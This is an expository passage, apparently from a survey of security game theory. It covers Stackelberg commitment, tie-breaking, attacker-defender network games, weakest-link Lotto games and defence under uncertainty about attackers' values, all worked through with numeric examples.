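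Assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour seems odd, but the usual justification is that the defender can break the tie itself by shifting its coverage slightly. If it guards node 1 for 34 percent of the time and node 2 for 66 percent, the attacker expects 1.98 from node 1 and 2.04 from node 2, so it strictly prefers node 2. The defender then loses 0.68 instead of 0.67.

The pessimistic assumption can also leave the defender with no best level of coverage. The loss keeps falling as coverage drops from 34 percent toward a third, but at exactly a third it jumps to 5.33. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, give this as the main reason researchers prefer the strong version, since a weak equilibrium may not exist. They add that ties are routine in security games, because a defender who wants to waste nothing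 usually makes several nodes equally attractive.

In some models, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour as part of the equilibrium. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) studies a defender who divides limited resources among several sites before the attacker chooses one. In equilibrium, the defender minimises the attacker's highest possible gain, even though the game is not zero-sum, and the attacker strikes whichever of its best options harms the defender least.

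A player who commits to a mixture has to decide how far to keep the opponent from indifference. Conitzer describes a small game in which a player gets 1 if both sides move at once, 2 by committing to a single action, and 2.49 by committing to a mixture of 0.49 and 0.51. Moving closer to an even mixture raises the payoff toward 2.5 but leaves the opponent closer to indifference, so an opponent who slightly misjudges the mixture may respond the wrong way.

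*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that this problem occurs in most games that are not zero-sum. The exact optimal commitment loses its advantage if the follower is even slightly unsure what the leader has committed to. Moving the commitment slightly away from the tie fixes this, and the leader's payoff approaches the full Stackelberg payoff as the follower makes more observations.

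A wider margin also protects against errors about the attacker's values. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) shows that such errors can do the defender great harm when the attacker is nearly indifferent between targets. With coverage of 34 and 66 percent, the attacker would switch to node 1 if that node were worth 3.1 to it instead of 3. With coverage of 40 and 60 percent, node 1 would have to be worth more than 4. The wider margin raises the defender's loss to 0.8, which is still half of what it would lose if both sides moved at once.

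Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that this fragility is normal. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is unique, and it is either a single action or an unstable mixture. Security games have more structure than randomly drawn ones, since the same value d_i appears wherever the guard is when node i falls. But the conclusion is easy to check in the guard game, where the attacker is indifferent among all the covered nodes and the defender's losses there, v·d_i/a_i, differ unless the ratios d_i/a_i are equal.

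Sometimes the defender cannot create a margin, because its patrols have to cover fixed groups of nodes. Guo and colleagues built an example with four nodes, one patrol and four permitted routes. The strong Stackelberg solution gives the defender a loss of a third, assuming the attacker strikes node 2. But every small change in the mix of routes makes some other node more attractive than node 2, so the smallest loss the defender can actually bring about near that solution is two thirds. A very different mix of routes reduces the loss to about a half. Computed case studies are needed to show how often this matters and how much it adds to the defender's loss.

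### When the defender pays for protection

In the guard game, the defender divides a fixed amount of protection. In *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State...* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012), the defender can buy as much protection as it wants. The defender is a state with two nodes, A and B, and it values A more. It first chooses security levels h_A and h_B. Each unit of security costs the same at either node. A terrorist group sees these levels and then attacks A, attacks B or does not attack. If it attacks, it may also choose how much effort, r, to put in. It pays a fixed cost for any attack, plus a cost for each unit of effort.

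The damage function D(h, r) gives the expected damage as a share of the node's value. The state loses d_i·D and the terrorist gains a_i·D. An attack on an unprotected node does full damage, so D is 1 when h is zero. More security reduces D, with diminishing returns, and D approaches zero as security grows without limit. More effort by the terrorist either raises D, also with diminishing returns, or has no effect, in which case the terrorist chooses only where to strike. Mathews and Lowenberg work backwards from the terrorist's choice to the state's.

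If the state knows which node the terrorist prefers, it gives that node at least as much protection as the other, even when the other is worth more to the state. Suppose the terrorist prefers A but the state has put more security at B. The terrorist will never attack B, because B is less valuable to it and better protected. The state could therefore do better by cutting security at B almost to the level at A, which would save money without changing what the terrorist does.

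The state can also decide where the attack will fall. Take the version in which the terrorist's effort makes no difference. The terrorist is indifferent when a_A·D(h_A) = a_B·D(h_B), or

D(h_A)/D(h_B) = a_B/a_A

The state prefers an attack on A when d_A·D(h_A) is less than d_B·D(h_B), or

D(h_A)/D(h_B) < d_B/d_A

The state therefore steers the attack to the node with the lower d_i/a_i, as in the guard game. That node is A if d_B/d_A is greater than a_B/a_A, and B if it is smaller. Like most of the literature, Mathews and Lowenberg assume that an indifferent terrorist attacks where the state would prefer. They note that slightly changing security at one node would achieve almost the same result without this assumption.

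The rule applies when the state protects both nodes but not heavily enough to prevent an attack. The state may do better by leaving a node unprotected or by deterring the terrorist altogether. Mathews and Lowenberg illustrate all three options with the damage function D = 1/(1 + h). In their examples, A is worth 1 to both the state and the terrorist, B is worth 0.8 to the state, and a unit of security costs 0.16.

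| B's value to the terrorist | Fixed cost of an attack | Security at A | Security at B | Where the attack falls | State's expected damage plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | A | 0.64 |
| 0.56 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.13 | A | 0.68 |
| 0.82 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.5 | B | 0.75 |
| 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.75 | 1.25 | No attack | 0.48 |

In the top row, the terrorist cares so little about B that the state can leave it undefended. As B becomes more attractive to the terrorist, the state has to give it some protection. Between the second and third rows, the terrorist's ratio rises above the state's ratio of 0.8, and the attack moves from A to B. In the last row, attacks are expensive enough to mount that the state can prevent one.

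The example in which the defender values nodes 1 and 2 at 8 and 2, and the attacker values them at 3 and 6, fits the ratio rule. Node 2 is worth a quarter as much as node 1 to the defender and twice as much to the attacker. Since 0.25 is less than 2, the defender should steer the attack to node 2, as it does in the guard game.

With the same values, the damage function from the table and no fixed cost of attack, the attacker in Mathews and Lowenberg's model still attacks node 2. If security costs 0.1 a unit, the defender buys 0.83 units for node 1 and 2.65 for node 2, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the two. If security costs 1 a unit, the defender buys 0.41 units for node 2 and none for node 1, even though it values node 1 four times as much, because the attacker still prefers node 2.

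The rule changes when the attacker can put more effort into a node it values more. For the damage function D = r/(r + h), the state steers the attack to A only if d_B/d_A is greater than √(a_B/a_A), rather than a_B/a_A. Suppose B is worth 0.8 times as much as A to the state and 0.7 times as much to the terrorist. Under the simple rule, the state steers the attack to A, because 0.8 is greater than 0.7. But the square root of 0.7 is about 0.84, so the state prefers an attack on B, where the terrorist will put in less effort. The result doesn't change in the running example, because the square root of 2 is still well above 0.25.

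This all assumes that protection makes a node less attractive. Mathews and Lowenberg acknowledge that some terrorists may want the prestige of hitting a heavily guarded site, but they set that case aside. Such terrorists would be much harder to steer, since extra guards could attract them.

### When the attacker may not be watching

A defender often can't tell whether anyone has been studying its patrols. Guards may be undercover, and surveillance takes time and money. If the attacker hasn't seen the coverage, the simultaneous game describes the situation better, and the best strategy to commit to is generally not a Nash strategy in that game.

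Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in many security games every optimal commitment strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender doesn't have to choose between the two. This holds when the attacker strikes one node and a guard who can cover a group of nodes together can also cover any part of that group and leave the rest. The idea behind the proof is that an optimal commitment holds the attacker's best gain to the lowest level the defender can achieve. Otherwise, the defender could add coverage at all of the attacker's best targets, trim it elsewhere, and lose less without driving the attacker to a new node.

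For example, the coverage of a third and two thirds is the best commitment if the attacker is watching, and a best response to the attacker's equilibrium strategy if the attacker isn't. Korzhyk and colleagues also modelled a defender who knows only the probability that the attacker can observe its strategy. They showed that a commitment strategy that is also a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium choice whatever that probability is. If there is an even chance that the attacker is watching, the defender in the example expects to lose 1.13, halfway between 0.67 and 1.6.

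That figure assumes that an attacker who isn't watching plays its equilibrium strategy, which it has no incentive to do. The cautious coverage of 80 and 20 percent removes that risk but gives up the gain from steering, since an attacker who saw it would strike node 2 and the defender would lose 1.6. A defender therefore needs some confidence in its beliefs about the attacker before it tries to steer. Whether it should publish or hide its defences also depends partly on those beliefs.

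At Los Angeles International Airport, software called ARMOR randomises police checkpoints and dog patrols. The condition on groups of nodes holds there because each team covers one place at a time. It doesn't naturally hold for US air marshals, who have to fly complete round trips. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but would then have to commit to not intervening if that flight were hijacked, and attackers would have to believe that commitment.

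Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the defender does much worse when both sides move at once than when it commits first. One patrol can cover either nodes 1 and 2 or nodes 3 and 4. The defender gets 9 or 10 if the attacker strikes node 1 and loses 2 or 3 if it strikes node 2, depending on whether the patrol covers the node. The attacker never strikes nodes 3 and 4 because they are worth too little to it. If the defender commits first, it sends the patrol to nodes 3 and 4 half the time, only to keep node 1 as tempting as node 2. The attacker strikes node 1, and the defender gets 9.5 on average. If both sides move at once, guarding nodes 3 and 4 achieves nothing, so the patrol always covers nodes 1 and 2. The attacker then prefers node 2, and the defender loses 2.

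Cases like this seem uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-node games for each of many combinations of guards, group sizes and permitted groups. With a single attack, the commitment strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 percent of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of permitted groups grew. The payoffs were random, not taken from a real airport or airline, but the result suggests that awkward patrol routes alone seldom force the defender to choose between a commitment strategy and a Nash strategy.

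Simultaneous attacks are a more serious problem, even when each guard can cover any single node. In another of their examples, the defender has one guard and the attacker strikes two of three nodes. If the attacker strikes node 1 when it is unguarded, the defender loses 11 and the attacker gains 3. If node 1 is guarded, the defender still loses 10 and the attacker gains 1. At nodes 2 and 3, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 2 for each unguarded node struck, but a strike on a guarded node leaves both sides with zero.

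A guard at node 1 hardly reduces the damage from an attack there. It helps mainly by keeping the attacker away, which works only if the attacker knows about it. A defender who commits first guards node 1 two thirds of the time and nodes 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each. The attacker strikes nodes 2 and 3, and the defender loses 5. If both sides move at once, a guard prevents more damage at whichever of nodes 2 and 3 the attacker is more likely to strike, so the defender leaves node 1 unguarded. The attacker always strikes node 1 and one of the other two, and the defender loses 12.5.

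In the random games with two or three attacks, the commitment strategy often failed to be a Nash strategy across a wide range of settings. Korzhyk and colleagues leave open how a defender should play such a game without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

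## When one node is worth far more than the rest

In the guard game, an attacker that always struck the same node would meet the guard there every time. But when each increase in protection costs more than the last, the defender may choose not to protect that node fully. The attacker may then strike it every time, even though the defender expects it.

Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta (2023), in *Attack and interception in networks*, worked out when this happens. Their attacker starts at one point in a network, picks a target node and travels to it along a path. Each node has its own defender, who chooses the probability c_i of stopping any attack that arrives there, at a cost of c_i²/2. Everyone chooses at the same time. A defender can stop attacks that are only passing through its node, but loses d_i only if the attacker successfully strikes that node, in which case the attacker gains a_i.

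Bloch and colleagues mostly assume that a_i = d_i, and they scale all values to lie below 1. They prove that if no two nodes have the same value, the Nash equilibrium is unique except for detours through unprotected nodes, which don't change anyone's payoff.

### When the attacker always strikes the same node

Suppose every node has a direct link to the attacker. The expected total loss for the defender of node i is q_id_i(1 − c_i) + c_i²/2. Slightly increasing protection c_i reduces the first term by q_id_i per unit and adds c_i per unit to the second, so the defender chooses c_i = q_id_i. If the attacker always strikes node i, its protection is d_i and the other nodes have no protection.

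When the two sides agree on a node's value, call it b_i. The attacker then gets b_i(1 − b_i) from node i and could get b_j from an unprotected node j. It therefore keeps striking node i only if

b_i(1 − b_i) ≥ b_j

In a larger network, this must hold for every node j that the attacker can reach without passing through i. Any node that the attacker can reach only through i must be worth no more than i.

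The left side peaks at 0.25, when b_i is 0.5. Beyond that point, a more valuable node is a less certain target because its owner protects it so heavily. If the attacker can reach another node worth more than 0.25 without passing through node i, it won't strike node i every time, however valuable node i is.

For an attack on node i to be certain, the node has to be worth at least 1/(1 − b_i) times as much as each of the others. That means ten times as much for a node worth 0.9 and twice as much for a node worth 0.5. Bloch and colleagues say that attacks are certain only in very asymmetric situations. That is true of valuable nodes, but a node worth 0.12 is also certain to be attacked if the next best is worth 0.1, since neither is worth much protection.

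*Attack and Interception in Networks* (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a terrorist in Baghdad choosing among seven cities along airline routes. New York is worth 0.8, London 0.71, and the least valuable city, Amman, 0.6. The terrorist would be certain to attack New York only if every city reachable without passing through New York were worth 0.16 or less. All seven are worth more than that, so the terrorist has to randomise.

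### The condition when the two sides disagree

The same reasoning works when the two sides value the nodes differently. If the attacker always strikes node i, the defender's own value determines its protection, so c_i = d_i. The attacker's values determine whether it would rather go elsewhere. For nodes with direct links to the attacker, the condition becomes

a_i(1 − d_i) ≥ a_j

Bloch and colleagues state this version in an appendix. The limit of 0.25 no longer applies, because the attacker's value a_i can rise without the defender's value d_i rising too. The node most likely to be attacked with certainty is one that the attacker values highly and its owner doesn't much mind losing. How much the other defenders value their nodes doesn't matter, because they expect no attack and buy no protection.

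Suppose two nodes are worth 0.6 and 0.3 to the attacker. The attacker always strikes node 1 if 0.6(1 − d_1) is at least 0.3, or equivalently if d_1 is at most 0.5. If d_1 is 0.4, the attacker gets 0.36 from node 1 and has no reason to switch. If d_1 is 0.6, it would get only 0.24, so it has to mix.

To find the mixture, set the expected gains from the two nodes equal:

0.6(1 − q_1d_1) = 0.3(1 − (1 − q_1)d_2)

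With d_1 = 0.6 and d_2 = 0.3, this gives q_1 ≈ 0.87. The table keeps d_2 at 0.3 and varies only the first defender's value.

| Node 1's value to its defender | Probability that the attacker strikes node 1 | Node 1's protection | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Defenders pay for protection in this game, so the level of protection depends on their own values, including the absolute size of those values, unlike in the guard game. The attacker pays nothing to attack, so only the ratios between its values matter.

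In the airline example, London is the attacker's best alternative to New York. With the attacker's values unchanged, New York would become a certain target only if its own loss from an attack were about 0.11 or less. It seems unlikely that a city would attract an attacker that much and have so little to lose. A famous monument that is cheap to repair fits the condition better.

### Stepping stones

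When the attacker has to pass through other nodes, it also chooses a route. As in the guard game, it expects the same gain from every node it sometimes attacks, so its attacks succeed most often at the one it values least. If several of these nodes lead to a better target, the attacker goes through the one it values least, because it is most likely to get through there.

Bloch and colleagues point out that this argument uses only the attacker's indifference between targets. When the two sides rank the nodes differently, the attacker's ranking determines the route. Suppose a website and a billing server both lead to a database, and the attacker sometimes strikes each of the three. It will reach the database through the website or the billing server, whichever it values less, even if the company values that one more.

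*Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks* (Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński, 2023) defines a "linker" as a node that has no direct link to the attacker and whose neighbours are all worth more to the attacker than it is. The attacker never strikes a linker, because it must first reach a more valuable neighbour. The linker's owner therefore spends nothing on protecting it, and attacks pass through freely. A forgotten test machine between two important servers would be a linker.

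Bloch and colleagues use the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie to illustrate how an attacker chooses a route. The bomb entered the airline system in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London before the flight to New York. They argue that the terrorists considered lax inspection when choosing this route. The example does not test the model, because many other routes might have seemed to fit it just as well afterwards.

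### How a richer target can hurt the attacker

An attacker can end up worse off when a node becomes more valuable, because the owner's extra protection can more than offset the increase in value. Suppose two directly linked nodes are worth 0.6 and 0.3 to both sides, so the attacker expects to gain 0.288. If the first node's value rises to 0.9 for both sides, the attacker's expected gain falls to 0.279.

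As long as the attacker can reach every node directly, it does better if only its own value for the node rises and worse if only the defender's value rises.

The result is different when one node is a stepping stone to another. Suppose the attacker can reach node 2 only through node 1. Node 1 is worth 0.5 to both its defender and the attacker, while node 2 is worth 0.3 to its defender and 0.6 to the attacker. The attacker strikes node 1 a third of the time and expects to gain 0.417 overall. If node 1's value to the attacker rises to 0.55 and nothing else changes, the attacker's expected gain falls to 0.384.

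The attacker now attacks node 1 about 60 percent of the time, so node 1's owner raises the node's protection from 0.17 to 0.30. The extra protection also stops attacks that pass through node 1 on their way to node 2. The attacker would do better if it could convince node 1's owner that its only target was node 2.

Adding a link can hurt the attacker as well. Bloch and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. In one of their examples, the attacker must pass through node 1, worth 0.25 to both sides, to reach node 2, worth 0.8. Solving their equations gives the attacker an expected gain of 0.2428, and adding a direct link to node 2 lowers it to 0.2420. The paper gives the first figure as 0.2456, which does not satisfy the equations, but its conclusion still holds.

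The new link lets every attack meant for node 2 reach it, whereas node 1 would otherwise stop a few. Node 2's owner therefore has more reason to protect it. The attacker shifts some attacks to node 1, whose owner then buys more protection too. Ignoring the new link wouldn't help the attacker unless the defenders knew that the attacker would ignore it. The attacker loses only about 0.3 percent, so the example proves that the effect exists but not that it matters much in practice.

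An attacker can also change how much defenders spend by giving up a target in advance. But Bloch and colleagues proved that this never helps the attacker when the nodes form a line and each is worth more than the one before.

### Separate owners or one defender

Unlike separate owners, a central defender who wants to minimise the sum of all losses and protection costs considers how protecting one node benefits those further along the path. Bloch and colleagues compare central defence with defence by separate owners for nodes in a line. In one example, four nodes are worth 0.24, 0.241, 0.242 and 0.5 to both sides, with the most valuable furthest from the attacker.

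| Node | Value | Protection, separate owners | Attack probability, separate owners | Protection, central defender | Attack probability, central defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.241 | 0 | 0 | 0.217 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 0 | 0 | 0.217 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.217 | 0.93 |

When each node has a separate owner, the attacker is certain to target the fourth node, and its owner has to protect it alone. A central defender spreads protection along the line, including to two nodes that the attacker never strikes. Four moderate barriers cost less than one strong one, because each extra unit of protection at the same node costs more than the last. Central defense lowers the attacker's expected gain from 0.25 to 0.18 and the defenders' total losses and costs from 0.375 to 0.28.

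The first node in the line may still object to central control. In another example, three nodes are worth 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Central control reduces their combined losses and costs from 0.49 to 0.42, but it raises the first node's from 0.116 to 0.197, because that node now pays for protection that mostly benefits the others. If the second node is worth 0.78 instead, the first node gains from central control. Bloch and colleagues suggest that the other nodes might have to subsidise the first, and they prove that the others gain enough to cover the subsidy whenever the attacker strikes every node both with and without central control.

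Central control also changes the effect of a new link. If the network is a line and one defender controls all the defenses, adding a link from the attacker's starting point to a later node never hurts the attacker.

### When losing one node means losing everything

So far, each node has had its own value. In a weakest-link network, the defender loses the whole network if it loses any one node, so each node is worth as much to the attacker as the whole network. The two sides can then disagree only about what the whole network is worth.

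Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, studied a more general version, in which the attacker wins by cutting the network in two. This may require capturing one node or several together. They call a group of nodes that is enough to cut the network, with no unnecessary nodes, a minimal cut set. Both sides compete at each node under the all-pay rule.

Let a be the value to the attacker of cutting the network and d the value to the defender of keeping it whole. If no two minimal cut sets share a node, the balance between the sides depends on

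α = d / (a × Σ 1/n_j)

where n_j is the number of nodes in cut set j. If m single nodes can each cut the network, α is d/(ma). More weak points therefore hurt the defender just as a smaller stake would, as they also did in Lillethun and Sharma's model of cyberwarfare.

The attacker never attacks more than one cut set at a time. In a network with several single-node cut sets, for example, the defender can choose one random amount and spend it at every node. An attacker who spends 3 at one node and 2 at another then wins only if the defender's amount is below 3, in which case the first attack is enough and the 2 is wasted. The attacker still has to choose its node at random so that the defender can't predict it.

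The attacker is less likely to attack a cut set with more nodes, since it has to win all of them. In one of Kovenock and Roberson's networks, the attacker can cut the network by winning either of two single nodes or all three nodes in a group. If it attacks, it chooses each single node with probability 3/7 and the group with probability 1/7. The defender protects both single nodes and one random member of the group.

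If cutting this network is worth 3 to the attacker and keeping it whole is worth 14 to the defender, α is 2. The attacker then refrains from attacking half the time and expects no net gain. If keeping the network whole is worth only 3.5 to the defender, α is 0.5. The attacker then always attacks, the defender leaves the whole network unprotected half the time, and the attacker expects a net gain of 1.5.

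The prediction of a single attack depends on the contest function. Kovenock and Roberson contrast their result with work by Derek Clark and Kai Konrad, who used the lottery contest function and found that the attacker strikes every node. Under that function, even a small effort has some chance of success, so an extra attack is worthwhile. Laboratory experiments, described later, have tested both predictions, and others have tested play when one battlefield is much larger than the rest.

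### Weakest links with fixed budgets

In the General Lotto version, unspent money is worthless and the two sides' values for the system can differ only in scale. The defender therefore maximises its chance of keeping the system and the attacker maximises its chance of breaking in, which makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum one.

If the defender has budget X, the attacker has budget Y, and there are n nodes, the defender keeps the system with probability X/(2nY) when X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise. Paarporn and Marden point out that this is what the defender would get in an ordinary Lotto game against an attacker with n times the budget. With equal budgets, the defender keeps the system half the time with one node, a sixth with three, and a twentieth with ten.

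*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) extends this model to defenders with several kinds of resource. The attacker chooses among types of attack, such as phishing and malware, and has a separate budget for each. The defender loses if any type of attack succeeds. Some of the defender's resources may work against only one type and others against several.

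In their two-type example, the attacker's budgets are 3 and 1. The defender has a specialist resource that works only against the first type and a generalist resource that is 80 percent as effective against the first type as against the second. Suppose the defender has 1 unit of the specialist resource and 4 of the generalist. If the defender uses the generalist resource only against the second type, their formula gives a 15 percent chance of keeping the system. Moving 55 percent of that resource to the first type raises the chance to 30 percent.

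Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn proved that the formula is exact for two attack types. For more types, they proved upper and lower bounds on the defender's chance of success. In a random example with five types, the bounds differed by less than 0.00000003 at every budget they tried. The formula may well be exact in general, but they have not proved it.

Many networks fall between these extremes, because one lost node destroys only part of the value. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) studies a defender who wants to keep as many links as possible and must win the nodes at both ends of a link to keep it. The paper solves the game for bipartite networks, whose nodes fall into two groups with links only between the groups. The equilibrium payoffs are the same for every such network. In other networks, the defender can guarantee at least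 the bipartite payoff, and the results suggest that more connected networks are easier to defend.

### Computing the equilibrium

In Bloch and colleagues' game, the hard part is finding out which nodes the attacker sometimes strikes. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński gave an algorithm that does this when the two sides' values differ:

1. Remove every linker and join its neighbours to one another.
2. Rank the remaining nodes by their value to the attacker. The nodes it strikes are always those from some point in the ranking upwards.
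3. For each possible cutoff, connect each node above it to the attacker directly if possible, and otherwise through its least valuable neighbour above the cutoff.
4. Find the cutoff at which the attack probabilities can add up to 1 while the attacker prefers the nodes above it to those below. Then solve for the attacker's gain.

The running time grows at most with the fourth power of the number of nodes, so the algorithm is practical for moderately sized networks. For the two nodes worth 0.6 and 0.3 to the attacker, it first tests whether both are targets. If the attacker's gain were 0.3, the attack probabilities would add up to 0.5/d_1. With d_1 = 0.6, the sum is 0.83, so the attacker has probability left over and strikes the second node too. With d_1 = 0.4, the sum is 1.25, which is more than 1, so the attacker strikes only the first.

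The defenders' values can affect which nodes the attacker strikes, contrary to another statement by Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński. Suppose three directly linked nodes are worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to the attacker. If each is worth 0.4 to its defender, the attacker mixes between the first two and expects to gain 0.44, so it ignores the third. If each is worth 0.95 to its defender, mixing between the first two would give the attacker only 0.29, so it strikes the third as well. The algorithm still gives the right answer because step 4 uses the defenders' values.

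A single defender with a limited budget faces a harder problem. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who places sensors on a network's links and an attacker who picks routes to one or more targets. The two sides can value each target differently.

If the attacker sees where the sensors are, it can quickly find its safest route with standard software. Its chance of getting through is the product of its chances on each link, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the safest route is a shortest path. But finding the best places for the sensors is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network.

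If the attacker knows only the probabilities of different sensor layouts, even finding the best route is NP-hard. Suppose a route has two stages, each with a left and a right branch. The defender watches both left branches half the time and both right branches the other half, and its sensors never miss. An attacker who goes left twice gets through half the time, but one who goes left and then right never does. No fixed risk on each branch can reproduce this pattern, so the shortest-path method fails.

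Lin and colleagues therefore use approximate methods. One method starts with sensors on every link that can take them, downgrades or removes them until the plan fits the limits on cost, computing capacity and false alarms, and then tries upgrades and swaps. On networks small enough to solve exactly, it came within 3.6 percent of the best fixed layout on average. A related method for randomised layouts gave defender payoffs within 0.5 percent of the exact solutions on average, both when the two sides moved at once and when the defender committed first. The researchers had no exact solutions for larger networks to compare with.

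Differing values add little difficulty if the attacker takes only one route. Lin and colleagues proved that the defender should then minimize the attacker's largest possible gain, a minimax rule much like the one in the guard game. To extend the rule to simultaneous attacks on several targets, they had to assume that the ratio between the two sides' stakes is the same at every target.

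## When the defender does not know the attacker's values

A defender that commits first can steer an attack towards a node it can spare, but only if it knows what the attacker wants. Usually it has just a range of possibilities. In game theory, an attacker type is one possible set of values that the attacker places on the nodes. The attacker knows its own type, but the defender has a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each type before it sees any attack.

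### Two possible attackers

Suppose again that the defender has one guard and values nodes 1 and 2 at 8 and 2. The attacker is either type X, with values 3 and 6, or type Y, with the defender's values, 8 and 2. The attacker sees the coverage before striking and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

A defender who knew it faced X would guard node 1 a third of the time and lose 0.67 on average. Against Y, it would guard node 1 80 percent of the time and lose 1.6. For any coverage of node 1 between those two levels, X strikes node 2 and Y strikes node 1. If y is the probability of type Y, the expected loss is

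(1 − y) × 2c_1 + y × 8(1 − c_1) = 8y + (2 − 10y)c_1

When y is above 0.2, the loss falls as c_1 rises, so the defender should guard node 1 with probability 0.8. It then loses 1.6 against either type. When y is below 0.2, the defender should guard node 1 with probability 1/3, and it loses 0.67 against X but 5.33 against Y. The defender should therefore act as if the attacker certainly shares its values whenever the chance of that is above one in five.

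Suppose y is 0.4. Without further information, the defender loses 1.6. If it could learn the type before setting its coverage, it would lose 0.67 against X and 1.6 against Y, or 1.04 on average. The difference of 0.56 is the value of information, the improvement in the defender's expected result from learning something before it acts. All of this value comes from cases where the attacker is X, because the defender was already prepared for Y. The value of information peaks at 0.75 when y is 0.2 and falls to zero when the defender is certain of the type.

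### A continuous range of attackers

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson's model allows a continuous range of attacker types. The defender spends money at each of two nodes, and its spending determines p_i, the probability that an attack on node i succeeds (1 − c_i in the guard game). Spending has diminishing returns and never brings p_i to zero. The attacker sees the defences and strikes the node with the higher a_i·p_i. In this model, the defender generally benefits from letting the attacker see the defences.

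The defender's prior gives some probability to every profile of attacker values within a set, though it can put most of the weight near the defender's own values. Under these assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium, and neither side randomises.

From the defender's point of view, the probability of an attack on node 1 is the probability that a_1·p_1 exceeds a_2·p_2. The defender can't calculate this from the attacker's average values alone. Suppose the two nodes are equally protected, a_2 is 1.5, and a_1 is 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. Node 1 is worth 1.9 to the attacker on average, but the attacker strikes node 2 nine times out of ten.

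Lowering p_1, the probability that an attack on node 1 succeeds, makes an attack on node 2 more likely, so a node can be too secure. Suppose each node is worth 10 to the defender, and the attacker's values for the two nodes are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Attacks on node 2 succeed 80 percent of the time, and the defender can't change that.

| Success probability at node 1 | Chance that the attacker strikes node 1 | Defender's expected loss |
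|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 8 |
| 40% | 25% | 7 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.25 |
| 0% | 0% | 8 |

Below 40 percent, further protection at node 1 hurts the defender even if it costs nothing. Attacks on node 1 already do little damage on average, and each one that the defender deflects goes to a node where it will probably succeed. Bier reports that every node has such a level, however important it is. A defender who can't improve a weak node may therefore do better to leave money unspent than to spend it on a strong one.

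### Nodes left open

A defender with a fixed budget may leave one node undefended. If that node is worth much less than the other, the attacker is unlikely to choose it, and the money is better spent on the other node. A larger budget makes it more likely that both nodes get some protection.

Bier used this result to criticise American security grants after 2001. Congress guaranteed each state 0.75 percent of the money for terrorism preparedness, so 40 percent of the total went out in equal shares regardless of risk. A separate programme for high-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Bier argued that such spending takes money from more important targets and can push attackers towards them.

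Mathews and Lowenberg likewise found that a state may leave undefended a node that the terrorist might attack. They also found that the state's best plan can make an attack more likely at the node it values more, or leave the expected damage higher there. In *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024), a defender who protects both sites has a lower expected loss at the site that the attacker is more likely to strike. The defender can still influence how likely an attack is at each site, but it can't be sure which one the attacker will choose.

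The defender's best level of protection also depends on K, the value of the attacker's alternative to attacking. When K is low, an increase makes protection more useful, because the defender can deter some attackers altogether. When K is high, attacks are rare and a further increase makes protection less useful. Bier suggests that the September 11 attacks led to more spending on defence because they showed that al-Qaeda's K was lower than people had believed.

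### One defender or many

Separate owners who shift risk to one another spend more in total than a single defender would. In Bier's model, this generally leaves them worse off overall.

Suppose two nodes are worth 10 each, the prior is the same as in the table, and spending s at a node lowers an attack's chance of success there to e^(−s). A central defender spends 1.6 on each node, and attacks succeed 20 percent of the time. Separate owners spend 2.3 each, which cuts the success rate to 10 percent but raises total losses and spending from 5.2 to 5.6.

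The gap grows with the number of nodes. In this example, a central defender with ten or more identical nodes protects none of them, because the chance of an attack on any one node is too small to justify the expense. Separate owners each spend 2.3 regardless of the number of nodes, so with 100 nodes they spend 230 in total to guard against a single attack that could cause a loss of at most 10. Bier notes that insurers, who cover many buildings at once, have more reason than a single owner to care where a deflected attack goes.

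If one node differs from a very large number of identical ones, the central defender should consider protecting only that node, and only if the attacker is more likely to strike it than any other node. This can hold even if the defender values the node less than the others. In Bier's example, a country where attackers are much more likely to strike synagogues than mosques should often protect only the synagogues, possibly even if it cares more about the mosques.

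### Where the prior comes from

All of these calculations need a prior, and defenders rarely have enough evidence about attackers to estimate one. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) inferred theirs from experts' rankings of targets. *Target-Hardening Decisions Based on Uncertain Multiattribute Terrorist Utility* (2011) also allows for things the attacker values but the defender hasn't thought of.

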